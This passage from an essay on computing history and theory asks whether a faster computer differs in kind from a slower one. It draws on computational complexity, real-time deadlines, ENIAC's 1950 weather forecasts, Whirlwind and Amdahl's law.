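Something computable in this sense may still be impossible to compute in practice. Šekrst and Skansi give the example of a conference with 400 philosophers, housing for only 100, and a list of pairs who do not get along. A computer could check every possible group of 100. Šekrst and Skansi put the number of groups at 3 × 10²⁷ and estimate that a supercomputer checking 10¹⁸ of them a second would need more than thirty years. Both figures are far too low, because the formula they use gives about 2 × 10⁹⁶ groups, which would take around 7 × 10⁷⁰ years to search. The correction strengthens their point. It also makes this a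 case where speed changes nothing that matters, because a computer a billion times faster would still need 7 × 10⁶¹ years.

The remaining premise is that two machines are of the same kind if they compute the same things. This is a legitimate criterion, but it is one of several and very coarse, since it puts a laptop, Babbage's engine and a clerk with endless paper in the same category. Turing would have accepted that grouping, since he used Babbage's engine to argue that electricity has no theoretical importance. But the criterion also fails to distinguish a good method from a hopeless one when both compute the same thing. A person can sort twenty numbered cards by hand in about a minute. A computer that sorted them by trying every possible order might have to go through 2.4 × 10¹⁸ of them, which would take fifteen years at 5 billion a second.

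Gwern Branwen's *Complexity no Bar to AI* uses an ant to make a similar point against the argument that humans must be able to understand anything an AI system can, because both belong to the same computability class. By that reasoning, an ant with galaxies of notebooks and billions of years could perhaps understand human civilisation. No ant has ever had these things, and even if one did, the understanding would be in the notebooks rather than in the ant.

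The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, shows how little computability rules out. People judge one another to be conscious after short exchanges, so suppose that a conversation never exceeds 10²⁰ bits. A table could then list every possible conversation up to that length, with a suitable next reply beside each, and a computer could pass the Turing test by looking up its replies. The table would be much too large for the observable universe, but it is finite, so the task is computable. Anyone who thinks that no computer could pass the test therefore has to argue about the resources it would need. The same reasoning applies to any task with a finite number of possible inputs, so computability cannot separate the tasks that a slow machine can do in practice from those it can't.

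The argument establishes that ENIAC and the laptop could compute the same things if they had unlimited time and memory. But people who say the laptop can do something ENIAC couldn't don't deny this, because they are talking about what each machine can do in the time available.

### What a billionfold speed-up buys

Computational complexity is the study of how the number of steps needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size, usually written *n*. Multiplying two *n*-digit numbers by the method taught in school takes about *n*² steps. Finding the prime factors of an *n*-digit number takes far more. With the fastest method known for an ordinary computer, Aaronson gives the number of steps as roughly 2 raised to the cube root of *n*.

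A constant-factor speed-up makes every step faster by the same multiple and leaves the method unchanged. How much it helps depends on how fast the number of steps grows with the size of the problem. At ENIAC's rate of 5,000 steps a second, a machine can perform 432 million steps in a day. A machine a billion times faster can perform 4.32 × 10¹⁷.

| Steps needed for size *n* | Largest problem for the slow machine | Largest problem for the fast machine | Gain |
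|---|---|---|---|
| *n* | 432 million | 4.32 × 10¹⁷ | a billionfold |
| *n*² | about 20,800 | about 657 million | about 31,600-fold |
| *n*³ | about 756 | about 756,000 | a thousandfold |
| 2ⁿ | 28 | 58 | 30 more |
| *n*! (every order of *n* things) | 11 | 19 | 8 more |

If a problem of size *n* needs *n*² steps and there is time for *T* steps, the largest solvable *n* is the square root of *T*. Making the computer a billion times faster therefore multiplies that *n* by the square root of a billion, or about 31,600. If the problem needs 2ⁿ steps, each extra unit of size doubles the work. A billion is about 2³⁰, so the same speed-up adds only about 30 to the largest solvable *n*.

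So the claim that speed changes nothing is badly wrong for problems in the top rows and nearly right for those in the bottom rows. Playing a film belongs near the top because the work grows roughly in proportion to the number of pixels. The difference between the rows matters for Steven Pinker's use of the exponential case in the debate over faster minds.

Even thirty more units can matter a great deal if something important lies between 28 and 58. From 1977, the United States government's standard cipher used keys of 56 binary digits, so an attacker trying every key would have to test up to 2⁵⁶ of them. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, built a machine that found a key this way in less than three days. The method was as old as the cipher, but machines had become fast enough to use it. The remedy was longer keys. Trying every 128-digit key takes 2⁷² times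 as much work, so another billionfold speed-up would still be far too small.

### Two theorems about time

Theorists have proved two results about whether extra speed matters that seem at first to conflict. Both concern Turing machines, idealised computers that read and write symbols on tapes of unlimited length.

According to the linear speed-up theorem, a Turing machine can always be redesigned to cut the number of steps it takes to solve a problem by any constant factor. If the original machine takes *f*(*n*) steps on an input of length *n* and the factor is *c*, a new machine with at least two tapes needs at most *f*(*n*)/*c* + 2*n* + 3 steps. The extra steps are mostly for reading the input.

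The redesign packs several symbols into one. A machine that reads a ten-digit number one digit at a time takes ten steps. If it treats each pair of digits as a single symbol, it takes five steps but has to tell a hundred symbols apart instead of ten.

This helps to explain why complexity theorists ignore constant factors. If a change of symbols can cut the number of steps a billionfold, such a cut can hardly make one problem fundamentally easier than another. The theorem therefore seems to support the view that speed changes nothing, but it covers only the number of steps, and steps can take different amounts of time. In a real machine, a larger set of symbols requires more time or hardware. ENIAC represented a digit by up to nine pulses. If it had used a ring of a hundred switches for each pair of digits, it would have had to count up to 99 pulses, and every addition would have taken several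 times as long.

The time hierarchy theorem, which Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved in 1965, supports the opposite view. It implies that with enough extra time, machines can solve problems that no machine could solve within the original limit. For instance, some problems can be solved in about *n*³ steps but not in *n*².

Aaronson outlines the proof. Suppose a machine limited to *n*² steps could always do the work of one allowed *n*³. One could then design a machine that used this shortcut to predict its own answer and still had time to give a different one. This is a contradiction, so the shortcut cannot exist.

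Time limits therefore affect what machines can do in principle as well as in practice. But *n*³ is larger than *n*² by a factor that grows with *n*. When *n* is a thousand, the longer limit allows a thousand times as many steps, and when *n* is a trillion, a trillion times as many. A faster processor provides the same multiple at every size, so the theorem does not show that the laptop and ENIAC differ in kind.

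The theorem also applies only to reasonably well-behaved time limits. Boris Trakhtenbrot and Allan Borodin independently proved that some peculiar limits can be raised enormously, for example from *T* steps to 2ᵀ, without making any new problems solvable.

Both theorems describe what happens as problems grow without end, but every problem anyone solves has a definite size. Strictly speaking, a statement about growth need not imply anything about *n* = 10,000. Aaronson includes this among the common criticisms of complexity theory, and replies that science always works with imperfect theories and that anyone who rejects what the best available theory implies should explain why.

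### When a quantitative gap becomes a qualitative one

Aaronson thinks the gaps complexity theorists study are usually so vast that people have to treat them as differences in quality as well as quantity. One such gap is between reading a 400-page book and reading every possible 400-page book. Another is between writing down a thousand-digit number and counting up to it.

Aaronson's best example may be the largest known prime number, which in 2011 was 2⁴³¹¹²⁶⁰⁹ − 1. Nobody would say that "the first prime larger than that" was known, even though it certainly exists and a computer could eventually find it. His explanation is that people have a fast method for writing out the digits of the record holder, but no method they can prove is fast for finding the next prime. So whether someone knows a number seems to depend partly on how long it would take to produce it.

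Aaronson's argument does not quite support the view that the laptop is a different kind of machine. He draws the line between polynomial growth, such as *n* or *n*², and exponential growth, such as 2ⁿ. He considers the gap between *n* and 2*n* steps too sensitive to the details of technology to be philosophically important, and the gap between a finite and an infinite number of steps too crude, because it ignores differences that people care about. A millionfold increase in processor speed is much more than a doubling, but it is still a constant factor that comes from technology. A method that needs 2ⁿ steps needs that many on both ENIAC and the laptop, so Aaronson's line distinguishes between kinds of methods and problems, but not between the two machines.

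The line between polynomial and exponential time is also a rough guide to what is practical, as Aaronson admits. A method that needs 1.00000001ⁿ steps counts as exponential, and one that needs *n*¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ steps counts as polynomial. Yet when *n* is a million, the first takes about one step and the second takes 10⁶⁰⁰⁰⁰. Such methods rarely turn up in practice, and Aaronson thinks philosophers could help explain why.

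### Do the limits bind in practice?

Branwen argues that complexity restricts real systems much less than it seems to. The essay replies to people who expect complexity to prevent AI from having large effects. One of them, the writer Ramez Naam, points out that computational chemistry is still hard even though a dollar buys trillions of times more computing power than it did in the 1950s. As Branwen reconstructs their reasoning, most important tasks are so hard that even the best machine can handle only slightly larger cases than its rivals can, and it gains only slightly more by doing so. On this view, everything important is in the bottom rows of the table.

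Branwen disputes almost every step. Growth rates often describe the worst case for a method that must always find the exact best answer, and people seldom need such a method. The travelling salesman problem, a standard example of a hard problem, is to find the shortest route through a set of cities. The faster machine in the table could handle 19 cities in a day by trying every order. Yet researchers have found exact solutions for as many as 85,900 cities. By 2007 they had a route through 1,904,711 cities around the world that was within 0.0474 percent of the shortest possible.

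These results show that worst-case growth can be a very misleading guide to practical problems. They are much weaker evidence for the power of speed, because no realistic speed-up could have extended the method of trying every order from 19 cities to 85,900. Most of the improvement must have come from better methods. The world tour also involved an easier problem, which was to find a route that is almost the shortest rather than the shortest.

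Some of Branwen's other examples change the task more openly. A warehouse robot doesn't need to see as well as a person if someone puts barcode markers on the floor. This is good engineering, and it may well be all the warehouse owner cares about, but it doesn't show that the robot can do the original task.

The essay also gives reasons why a constant factor can matter in practice. Careful programming and specialised hardware can make a program faster by several orders of magnitude, and in competition a small advantage can bring a large reward. Branwen calculates from chess ratings that in 2016 the program Komodo would have had an expected score of 94 percent in a game against Magnus Carlsen at his peak, and a 99.8 percent chance of winning a five-game match. The match calculation ignores draws, so the exact figure is doubtful, but an advantage in each game does add up over several. By the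 same reasoning, being able to solve problems of size 58 could be extremely valuable to someone whose rivals are limited to 28.

Branwen concludes that complexity classes offer little guidance about what humans or AI systems can do. That seems right for planning routes, but it is too strong as a general claim. Aaronson points out that researchers also study average cases, and almost all of them believe some problems are hard on typical inputs as well as in the worst case. Modern cryptography depends on this. Branwen answers that spies rarely have to solve the hard problem, because they can steal the key or tamper with the computer while it is being shipped.

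## Tasks that must be finished in time

Cryptographers choose keys long enough that the secret will no longer matter by the time an attacker finishes the search. Many everyday tasks also have a deadline after which a correct answer is worthless, so a machine's speed can determine whether it can do them at all.

### Hard, firm and soft deadlines

In a real-time task, a correct answer that comes after the deadline counts as a failure. Shin and Ramanathan, in *Real-Time Computing*, a survey for engineers, sort deadlines by what happens when a computer misses one:

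- A deadline is hard if missing it can be catastrophic. If anti-lock brakes respond too late to a locked wheel, the car may spin.
- A deadline is firm if a late result is useless but does little damage. A video player that finishes a frame after its moment has passed simply skips it.
- A deadline is soft if a late result loses its value gradually, as when a web page takes ten seconds to load.

Hard and firm deadlines fit the definition exactly. When a deadline is soft, a slower machine does the task less well, and the difference in speed may remain a difference of degree.

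A machine can do a task quickly without the task being real-time. ENIAC could calculate the paths of some shells faster than the shells could fly them, but the Army wanted printed tables for gunners to use later, and the tables would have been just as accurate if each path had taken an hour to calculate.

### The step budget

Suppose a task needs *N* steps and has to finish within *d* seconds. A machine with operation rate *R* can take at most *R* × *d* steps in that time, which is its step budget. It can finish only if

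*R* × *d* ≥ *N*, or equivalently *R* ≥ *N*/*d*.

Shin and Ramanathan describe an air-defence system that has to destroy an incoming missile within 15 seconds of detecting it, which leaves 0.2 seconds to identify it. If identification takes a million steps, the computer must perform at least 1,000,000 ÷ 0.2, or 5 million, operations a second. The 2002 Dell can perform a billion steps in 0.2 seconds at full speed. If it were slowed to ENIAC's 5,000 operations a second, it could perform only 1,000 steps in that time and would take more than three minutes to identify the missile.

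The operation rate can take any value between these two, but the inequality either holds or it doesn't, so a continuous difference in speed produces a yes-or-no difference in what a machine can do. In Adler's scheme, the threshold *N*/*d* makes this a superficial difference in kind.

A computer with time to run enough steps may still miss a deadline, because it also has to run them in a suitable order. Shin and Ramanathan give an example with six jobs and two processors, in which one job is due at time 16 and another at time 31. Someone who wanted the whole batch done soon would choose a schedule that completes all six jobs by time 26, but that schedule misses the deadline at time 16. Another schedule takes until time 31 and meets both deadlines.

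The budget also has to cover the worst moment, not just the average one. *Real-Time Systems* (Vardanega, 2014), a set of lecture slides, quotes computer scientist John Stankovic's 1988 warning that real-time computing is not equivalent to fast computing. The slides illustrate it with the first space shuttle flight, in 1981. The system had a 1 in 67 chance of briefly overloading while starting up, and it did. Lecturers repeat the warning so often that *An important fact about real time computing* (yodaiken, 2000), a message to a programmers' mailing list, advised readers not to take it too far. An engineer can control a robot if delays are reliably under 50 microseconds, but not if they are reliably ten minutes.

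### A film at ENIAC's speed

A high-definition frame has 2,073,600 pixels (1,920 by 1,080). Suppose the slowed Dell performs only one addition per pixel, which is close to the minimum if every pixel changes between frames.

2,073,600 ÷ 5,000 ≈ 415 seconds for each frame

415 × 30 ≈ 12,400 seconds, or about 3.5 hours, for one second of film at 30 frames a second

Each frame is due a thirtieth of a second after the last. The slowed Dell can perform 166 additions in that time, which makes it about 12,400 times too slow.

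Real films need more work because they are compressed. Much of a frame is stored as instructions to copy a block of pixels from an earlier frame, shift it slightly and correct it. The computer must unpack these instructions, calculate the corrections and convert the colours. This takes very roughly a hundred operations per pixel, though the number varies with the film and the program. At that rate, one second of film takes the slowed Dell about 14 days.

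The required rate also depends heavily on the size of the picture:

| Film | Pixels per frame | Frames per second | Rate needed at 1 operation per pixel | Rate needed at 100 operations per pixel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small web video, 320 by 240 | 76,800 | 15 | 1.2 million | 115 million |
| American DVD, 720 by 480 | 345,600 | 30 | 10.4 million | 1.04 billion |
| High definition, 1,920 by 1,080 | 2,073,600 | 30 | 62.2 million | 6.2 billion |

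By these figures even the full-speed Dell, with its 5 billion instructions a second, can play a DVD but not a high-definition film. (It might do better in practice, since its processor has some instructions that work on several pixels at once.)

A machine at ENIAC's speed could play a film as it arrives if the film were small enough. At 12 frames a second and one addition per pixel, 5,000 additions a second are enough for 416 pixels, or a grid of about 20 by 20, which could show a crude bouncing ball.

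### Why a film needs so many frames

The frame rate needed to show motion depends on human vision. In experiments published in 1912, the psychologist Max Wertheimer showed people two lines in different places, one after the other. When the gap between them was about 200 milliseconds, people saw two lines appear in turn. At about 60 milliseconds, they saw a single line move. At about 30 milliseconds, both lines seemed to be there at once. These times vary with the brightness of the lines and the distance between them.

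Film-makers found similar limits by trial and error. Animators often use only 12 drawings a second, and 24 frames a second became the cinema standard when sound arrived. Flicker is a separate problem with a higher threshold. In a bright picture, many people notice it below about 50 flashes a second, so film projectors flash each frame two or three times. A computer doesn't need to produce extra frames to prevent flicker if the screen can repeat a frame by itself.

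Still pictures don't begin to look like motion at one exact frame rate. A slowly drifting cloud may look smooth at 8 frames a second, while a fast sideways sweep of the camera can look jerky at 24. The slowed Dell is far too slow for either rate. Even at 12 frames a second and one addition per pixel, a high-definition film needs 25 million operations a second, about 5,000 times what the machine can do, so it would show only eight or nine frames an hour.

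Whether seven minutes a frame is too slow also depends on what the frames show. Some weather satellites send a new picture every ten or fifteen minutes, and at one addition per pixel the slowed Dell could show each picture before the next arrived.

### The weather forecasts of 1950

ENIAC once came very close to a deadline set by the weather. In *Numerical Integration of the Barotropic Vorticity Equation*, Charney, Fjørtoft and von Neumann (1950) describe four 24-hour forecasts they computed on it. They treated the atmosphere as a single layer about five and a half kilometres up, and assumed that air keeps its spin, including the part due to the Earth's rotation, as the wind carries it. At each point on a grid with 736-kilometre spacing, the program calculated how the spin was changing and how this affected the pattern of high and low pressure. It then moved the map forward by one, two or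 three hours and repeated the calculation.

A 24-hour forecast took ENIAC about 24 hours to compute. The team described itself as "just able to keep pace with the weather", so each forecast would have been ready just as the weather it predicted arrived. All four forecasts were for days in January and February 1949, and their outcomes were known a year before the team began.

*The ENIAC Forecasts* (Lynch, 2008) quotes Jule Charney's later comment that the delay was "purely a technological problem". He was right as far as the science went, because the team wanted to know whether the equation could predict the weather at all, and that question had no deadline. But the result came too late for any forecaster to use.

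Lynch programmed the same method on a Sony laptop, with starting data from a modern reconstruction of the weather of 1949. The main part of a 24-hour forecast took about 30 milliseconds. *Forecasts by PHONIAC* (Lynch and Lynch, 2008) reports that the program took less than a second when moved to a Nokia 6300 mobile phone. The two forecasts agreed to within a centimetre in the height of the pressure surface. The table adds three other times for the same forecast and shows how much warning each would have given if the observations had been available at once.

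| Machine | Time to compute a 24-hour forecast | Warning left |
|---|---|---|
| ENIAC, 1950 | about 24 hours | none |
| ENIAC with a practised routine (the team's estimate) | 12 hours | 12 hours |
| IBM 5110 desktop, late 1970s | about an hour | 23 hours |
| Computer at the Institute for Advanced Study, about 1952 | 5 minutes | 23 hours 55 minutes |
| Nokia 6300, 2008 | under a second | almost 24 hours |
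| Sony laptop, 2008 | 0.03 seconds | almost 24 hours |

Cutting the computing time from 24 hours to five minutes is a speed-up of 288 times, and it turns a useless forecast into one with nearly a full day's warning. A further speed-up of 10,000 times, to 0.03 seconds, adds only five minutes of warning. The larger improvement matters much less because the forecast was already finished in time. Forecasters can use the spare time for a more detailed forecast. Halving the distance between grid points gives four times as many points and usually requires time steps half as long, so it takes at least eight times the work.

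Every machine in the table did the same calculation, so these forecasts allow a rough comparison of speed. Lynch puts the ratio between ENIAC and the laptop at about three million to one, which agrees with 24 hours divided by 30 milliseconds (2.9 million). But Lynch rightly doubts that the ratio has a precise meaning, since ENIAC's 24 hours included handling punched cards, while the laptop's 30 milliseconds left out loading the data and drawing the maps.

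Handling punched cards greatly lengthened each forecast. Charney and colleagues report that the four forecasts together took about a million multiplications and divisions and 100,000 cards, or 250,000 operations and 25,000 cards each. The original ENIAC took 2.8 milliseconds per multiplication, so it could do 250,000 in about 12 minutes. The converted machine was slower and divisions took longer, so the arithmetic may have taken an hour or two. If ENIAC punched and read each card once, that alone took more than seven hours. People then had to sort the cards and merge them in the right order. According to Lynch, each time step involved 14 card operations because ENIAC had so little memory.

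With enough memory, ENIAC's operation rate would have been ample. Suppose each multiplication or division comes with ten other operations, such as additions and transfers to and from memory. A forecast then takes 2.75 million operations, and the slowed Dell, at 5,000 operations a second, could finish it in about nine minutes. That rate is 12,400 times too low for the film, but 32 operations a second would be enough to keep pace with the weather. So the forecasts are good evidence that cutting a task's total time can create a new ability, but poor evidence about operation rate.

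### Is the threshold in the machine?

Factors outside the computer set these thresholds. The film's depends on human eyesight, and the forecast's depends on the weather. Shin and Ramanathan write, "The deadlines come from the application." Someone could therefore object that the slow and fast machines differ only in speed, and that any difference in kind lies in the people or events around them.

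The threshold does lie outside the machine, but the conclusion does not follow. If the slowed Dell and the full-speed Dell play the same DVD for the same viewer, neither the DVD nor the viewer can explain why only one computer keeps up. The explanation has to be the operation rate, which is a fact about the computers. Similarly, whether a key opens a door depends on the lock, but if one key opens it and another doesn't, the reason is the shape of the keys.

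The objection does show that a machine can lose an ability without changing. If the Dell's owner replaces the DVD with a high-definition film, the same computer may be too slow to play it. A missed deadline is therefore better evidence that the tasks differ than that the machines do.

People can also move some deadlines, and the more easily they can move a deadline, the less we can conclude about a computer that misses it. If an office needs a report by Friday only because someone picked Friday, a computer that finishes on Monday is too slow, but it would be fast enough if someone sent an email changing the deadline. People can't postpone a missile's arrival that way.

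### Meeting a deadline with a better method

A faster processor raises *R*, but a programmer can also meet a deadline by reducing *N*. Suppose a robot has half a second to catch a ball, and its camera produces pictures of 320 by 240 pixels. A program that performs 18 operations on every pixel needs about 1.4 million operations per picture. At a million operations a second, a processor would take about 1.4 seconds, so the ball would go past before it finished the first picture.

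A better program could start with one pixel in every sixteen, which takes 86,400 operations, or less than a tenth of a second. Once it had found the ball, it could search only a small square around the last known position. A square of 20 by 20 pixels takes 7,200 operations, or about 7 milliseconds. The robot can now track the ball with the same processor, because most of the picture has nothing to do with the ball and the program can skip it.

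The forecasters of 1950 also saved steps by simplifying the equations. The fuller equations of the atmosphere allow waves that travel at about 300 metres a second. To keep the calculation stable with these waves, each time step would have had to be about 15 minutes or less, and a day's forecast would have taken nearly a hundred steps. Partly for this reason, Charney and colleagues chose an equation without them. They tried steps of one, two and three hours and got practically identical forecasts, so they could forecast a day in eight three-hour steps.

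How far a programmer can reduce *N* depends on what the answer is for and how good it has to be. The simplest forecast, which meteorologists call persistence, is that tomorrow will be the same as today, and it takes no computing. Lynch compared the re-created ENIAC forecasts with persistence. Persistence had smaller errors by one standard measure in three of the four cases, though two of those were nearly ties. The ENIAC forecasts scored better in all four cases, and clearly better in three, on how well they predicted the slopes of the pressure surface, which are closely related to the winds.

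A more accurate method can also be harder to finish by a deadline. In *M-ENIAC*, Brecht and Bihlo (2023) repeated the forecasts with neural networks trained to satisfy the equation, and they report more accurate solutions than the ENIAC method gave. But training such networks almost certainly takes more arithmetic than ENIAC could have done in a day.

The savings from any method are also limited. If every pixel changes unpredictably, the computer has to process each one. A programmer could pack five two-digit pixels into one of ENIAC's ten-digit numbers and change all five with a single addition. That would reduce the time for a high-definition frame from 415 seconds to 83, which is still about 2,500 times too long.

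Every task has a minimum number of steps needed to complete it, *N*<sub>min</sub>, and a machine with a rate below *N*<sub>min</sub>/*d* will miss the deadline whatever program it runs. People seldom know *N*<sub>min</sub>, so a missed deadline may only mean that nobody has written a good enough program. A claim that a machine is too slow is therefore safest when the gap is as wide as it is for the film.

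### Films computed in advance

A film can be computed before anyone watches it. Animation studios often spend hours of computing on a single frame, and viewers later see 24 frames a second. The slowed Dell could likewise decode a film in advance, store the frames and play them once they were all ready. Decoding a two-hour high-definition film would take nearly three years at one operation per pixel and about 284 years at a hundred.

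Even then, 62 million pixels would have to move from the disk to the screen every second to play the frames, which would fill about 1.3 terabytes at three bytes a pixel. A processor that performs 5,000 operations a second could not copy the pixels one at a time fast enough, so separate hardware would have to do it.

Still, the objection succeeds for any film that already exists. If people can wait, the computer does not have to decode the film as fast as it plays. But the objection fails when the next input depends on the last output. In a flight simulator, the pilot moves the controls, the computer works out how the aircraft responds, and the pilot reacts to that response. Nobody can compute the flight in advance without knowing what the pilot will do, and there are too many possible flights to compute them all beforehand. If the pilot chooses among ten positions of the control stick ten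 times a second, there are 10⁶⁰⁰ possible flights in the first minute.

### Whirlwind

Whirlwind, a computer built at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, began as a flight simulator of this type. According to Lemelson-MIT's *Robert Everett and Jay Forrester*, the United States Navy gave Everett and Forrester the contract in 1944. They knew that existing calculating machines took days to solve such problems and would be useless for a simulator that had to react instantly. The project started with analogue equipment. MIT Black History's *Joe Thompson and Whirlwind, 1951* reports that the team switched to a digital design immediately after going to see ENIAC.

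Everett (1951) explains in *The Whirlwind I computer* how the need to keep up with real events affected the design. Whirlwind used numbers of only 16 binary digits, or about four and a half decimal digits, while ENIAC used ten decimal digits. In a control system, the computer usually receives a new measurement soon after it acts, so small rounding errors seldom build up. Greater precision was possible, but it made programs run more slowly.

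Whirlwind performed 20,000 operations a second, which Everett placed at the lower edge of the desired range. The target had been 50,000, and only the memory was too slow to reach it. If a simulator had to respond 20 times a second, Whirlwind could perform 1,000 operations for each response. The original ENIAC could have performed 250 additions in that time, and ENIAC after its conversion about 40.

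Whirlwind was four times as fast as the original ENIAC, but that does not seem enough to explain why it could do this work and ENIAC couldn't. Other differences must explain much of it. Whirlwind kept its instructions and data in 1,280 fast memory registers, and it could take measurements directly from other equipment. Ohio State's *The emergence of graphics technology* describes how Whirlwind received an aircraft's position from a radar station and showed it on a screen, over an outline of the Massachusetts coast. ENIAC would have needed someone to punch the position on a card.

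Reliability mattered as well, because a computer performs no operations while it is broken down. Lynch notes that ENIAC typically ran for only a few hours between failures. Such failures were a nuisance for the forecasters but could be fatal in air traffic control. Everett recommended running three identical machines and using the majority result when their outputs differed. If each worked 98 percent of the time, all three would be down at once for about four minutes a year.

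Everett, however, did not think extra machines were a good substitute for speed. He considered one fast computer much better for large control problems than two simpler ones of half the speed, because computers that have to communicate run into many of the same difficulties as people who do.

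## Whether time, machines or people can make up for speed

Everett preferred one fast computer to two slower ones. The historian Paul Ceruzzi makes a stronger claim in *Faster, Faster*, the ENIAC chapter of his book *Reckoners*. ENIAC was about 500 times faster than the electromechanical computers of its day, which used relays or turning wheels, and Ceruzzi thinks this made it "an entirely different type of machine". The builders of relay computers could always describe a machine's power as the number of people it replaced, but in his view ENIAC took on work that no number of people could have done.

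By this criterion, two things differ in kind if no amount of the lesser would equal the greater. Ceruzzi illustrates it with horses. Matthew Boulton and James Watt rated their steam engines by how many horses each could replace. But a team of horses with the same total horsepower as a modern diesel locomotive could never replace it, because even if they were all hitched up, no one could get them to pull in the same direction. Ceruzzi thinks people have the same problem, because a computing team that grows too large cannot coordinate its work.

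The main reason the horses would fail may be speed rather than coordination. Farmers in the American West used teams of more than thirty horses to pull combine harvesters, and a better harness might have allowed more. But a horse gallops at perhaps 40 miles an hour, and a thousand horses in harness go no faster than one, so no team could pull an express train at 100 miles an hour, however well it was organised.

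People continued to measure ENIAC against human computers. The War Department (1946), in the press release announcing the machine, said that its first problem would have taken 100 man-years by hand. In GBH Openvault's *Machine That Changed The World, The; Interview with Paul Ceruzzi, 1991* (1991), Ceruzzi himself says that ENIAC could do about six months of the country's human computing in a week. So people could still calculate how many human computers would match ENIAC, but whether that many could have done the work depends on the kind of work.

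### One trajectory by three methods

The Army paid for ENIAC because it needed firing tables, which tell gunners what angle to set for each range. Before ENIAC, people calculated the trajectories with desk calculators or a differential analyser, a machine that represented quantities with turning discs instead of digits. Weik's *The ENIAC Story* (1961) gives times for calculating the trajectory of a shell that flies for 60 seconds. APS News' *August 1946* (2002) has two sets of figures on the same page.

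| | Desk calculator | Differential analyser | ENIAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ceruzzi | at least several hours | about 20 minutes | 20 seconds |
| University of Pennsylvania | 12 hours | not given | 30 seconds |
| Weik | about 20 hours | 15 minutes | 30 seconds |
| APS News | 20 hours, or up to 40 | 15 minutes, or about 30 | 30 seconds |

Some of the disagreement probably arises because shells with longer flights take more arithmetic. Estimates of ENIAC's lead over other machines vary too. Ceruzzi's chapter also equates an hour of ENIAC's work with 15 days of the Bell Labs Model V's, a ratio of 360. The War Department claimed a ratio of 1,000. In Computerwoche's *ENIAC co-inventor explodes myths*, J. Presper Eckert, ENIAC's chief engineer, said ENIAC was 1,500 times as fast as the Harvard Mark I.

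By Weik's figures, ENIAC was 2,400 times as fast as a person with a desk calculator (20 hours divided by 30 seconds). So 2,400 people, each calculating a different trajectory, would have kept up with it. The work on a firing table can be divided this way because the table needs many trajectories and none depends on the result of another. Invention & Technology's *Female Computers, Unsung Heroes of World War II* says the women who did this work received different assignments for the same table. The War Department put the staff at about 200, and Light's *When Computers Were Women* counts nearly 200 young women. Matching ENIAC would have taken twelve such staffs. That would have been expensive and hard to arrange in wartime, but the women would not have needed to coordinate much more than they already did.

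The War Department also said that weapons never piled up in depots for lack of firing tables, because the Army had used every computing facility and person it could find. That claim comes from a press release, which may flatter the Army, and Ceruzzi writes that by mid-1942 officers knew they could not keep up with demand. But ENIAC was finished only after the war ended, so people and analysers must have produced all the wartime tables. Firing tables, the job the Army built ENIAC for, are therefore poor evidence that ENIAC did work people could not do.

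### Divisible and serial work

A single trajectory is much harder to divide among people. U.S. Army Ordnance's *Historical Monograph, Electronic Computers Within the Ordnance Corps* (1961) describes ENIAC as built mainly to solve the equations "by a step-by-step process". A person uses the shell's present position and velocity to work out the air resistance, then uses that to work out the position and velocity a moment later. The next step starts from those new values, so nobody can begin step 50 until somebody has finished step 49. Work like this is serial, meaning that its steps must be done in order and extra workers cannot shorten it. Work is divisible if people can do its parts at the same time.

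If 2,400 people had only one trajectory to calculate, nearly all of them would be waiting. A few could share the arithmetic within each step. But the group would have to be 1,200 times as fast as one person to finish before a 60-second shell landed, and a single step contains far fewer than 1,200 calculations that people could do at once.

The step budget can be extended to cover a group of machines. Suppose a task takes *N* steps in total, and the longest chain in which each step needs the result of the one before is *S* steps long. For *m* machines with operation rate *R* to finish within *d* seconds, two things must be true:

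*m* × *R* × *d* ≥ *N*

*R* × *d* ≥ *S*

Extra machines raise *m*, which appears only in the upper line, while extra time raises *d*, which helps with both lines. So one slow machine with enough memory will do if there is no deadline. Many slow machines may be able to meet a deadline, but if *R* × *d* is less than *S*, no number of them can, unless someone finds a method with a shorter chain.

Weather forecasting combines both types of work. In 1922 the meteorologist Lewis Fry Richardson imagined 64,000 people in a round hall, each calculating the weather for a small part of the globe and passing results to their neighbours. A conductor in the middle would shine a rosy light on those getting ahead and a blue one on those falling behind. Nobody tried it, but Richardson evidently thought a very large team could coordinate its work if it was regular enough.

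The people in the hall could all work at once, but they would have to finish one time step before starting the next. If Richardson halved the distance between points on the map, he could hire more people for the extra points, but the extra time steps would still make the forecast take about twice as long.

### Amdahl's law

Most jobs have some parts that can be done at the same time and others that must be done in order. In 1967 the IBM engineer Gene Amdahl argued in *Validity of the single processor approach to achieving large scale computing capabilities* that, for this reason, computers with many processors would give less of a speedup than their builders expected. He made the argument in words, but the formula now called Amdahl's law is easy to derive from it.

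Let the whole job take one unit of time. Someone makes a fraction *f* of it *k* times faster and leaves the rest alone. The rest still takes 1 − *f*, and the improved part now takes *f*/*k*. The old time divided by the new time is therefore

speed-up = 1/((1 − *f*) + *f*/*k*)

If 90 percent of a job becomes 1,000 times faster, the whole job takes 0.1 + 0.0009 = 0.1009 of its original time, so it is only about 9.9 times faster. A job that took an hour now takes about six minutes and three seconds. Six of those minutes are spent on the part that didn't get faster, so even making the other part infinitely fast would save only about three more seconds.

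| Share of the job made faster | 10 times faster | 1,000 times faster | Infinitely fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 91 | 100 |
| 99.9% | 9.9 | 500 | 1,000 |

According to the War Department, ENIAC's first problem took two weeks, of which only two hours were electronic computing. People spent the rest reviewing the results and running the machine. An infinitely fast ENIAC would have saved only those two hours. Ceruzzi identifies the problem as a test of a hydrogen bomb design and says that it needed a million punched cards. Reading each card once, at half a second each, would have taken nearly six days. *Mathematical Marvel* (1946), in the New Zealand newspaper The Press, left out the two weeks and reported that ENIAC had done a year's work for 100 men in two hours. Assuming a 2,000-hour working year, that makes ENIAC 100,000 times as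 fast as a person, but only about 2,500 times as fast over the full two weeks.

The formula works whether *k* is the speed of a better processor or the number of processors sharing the work, but *f* is usually different. A processor that runs 1,000 times faster shortens all the arithmetic, including the serial part. A thousand extra processors shorten only the divisible part. This is the best general reason for preferring one fast machine to many slow ones. (The formula also matters to arguments about sped-up researchers, who might still have to wait for their experiments.)

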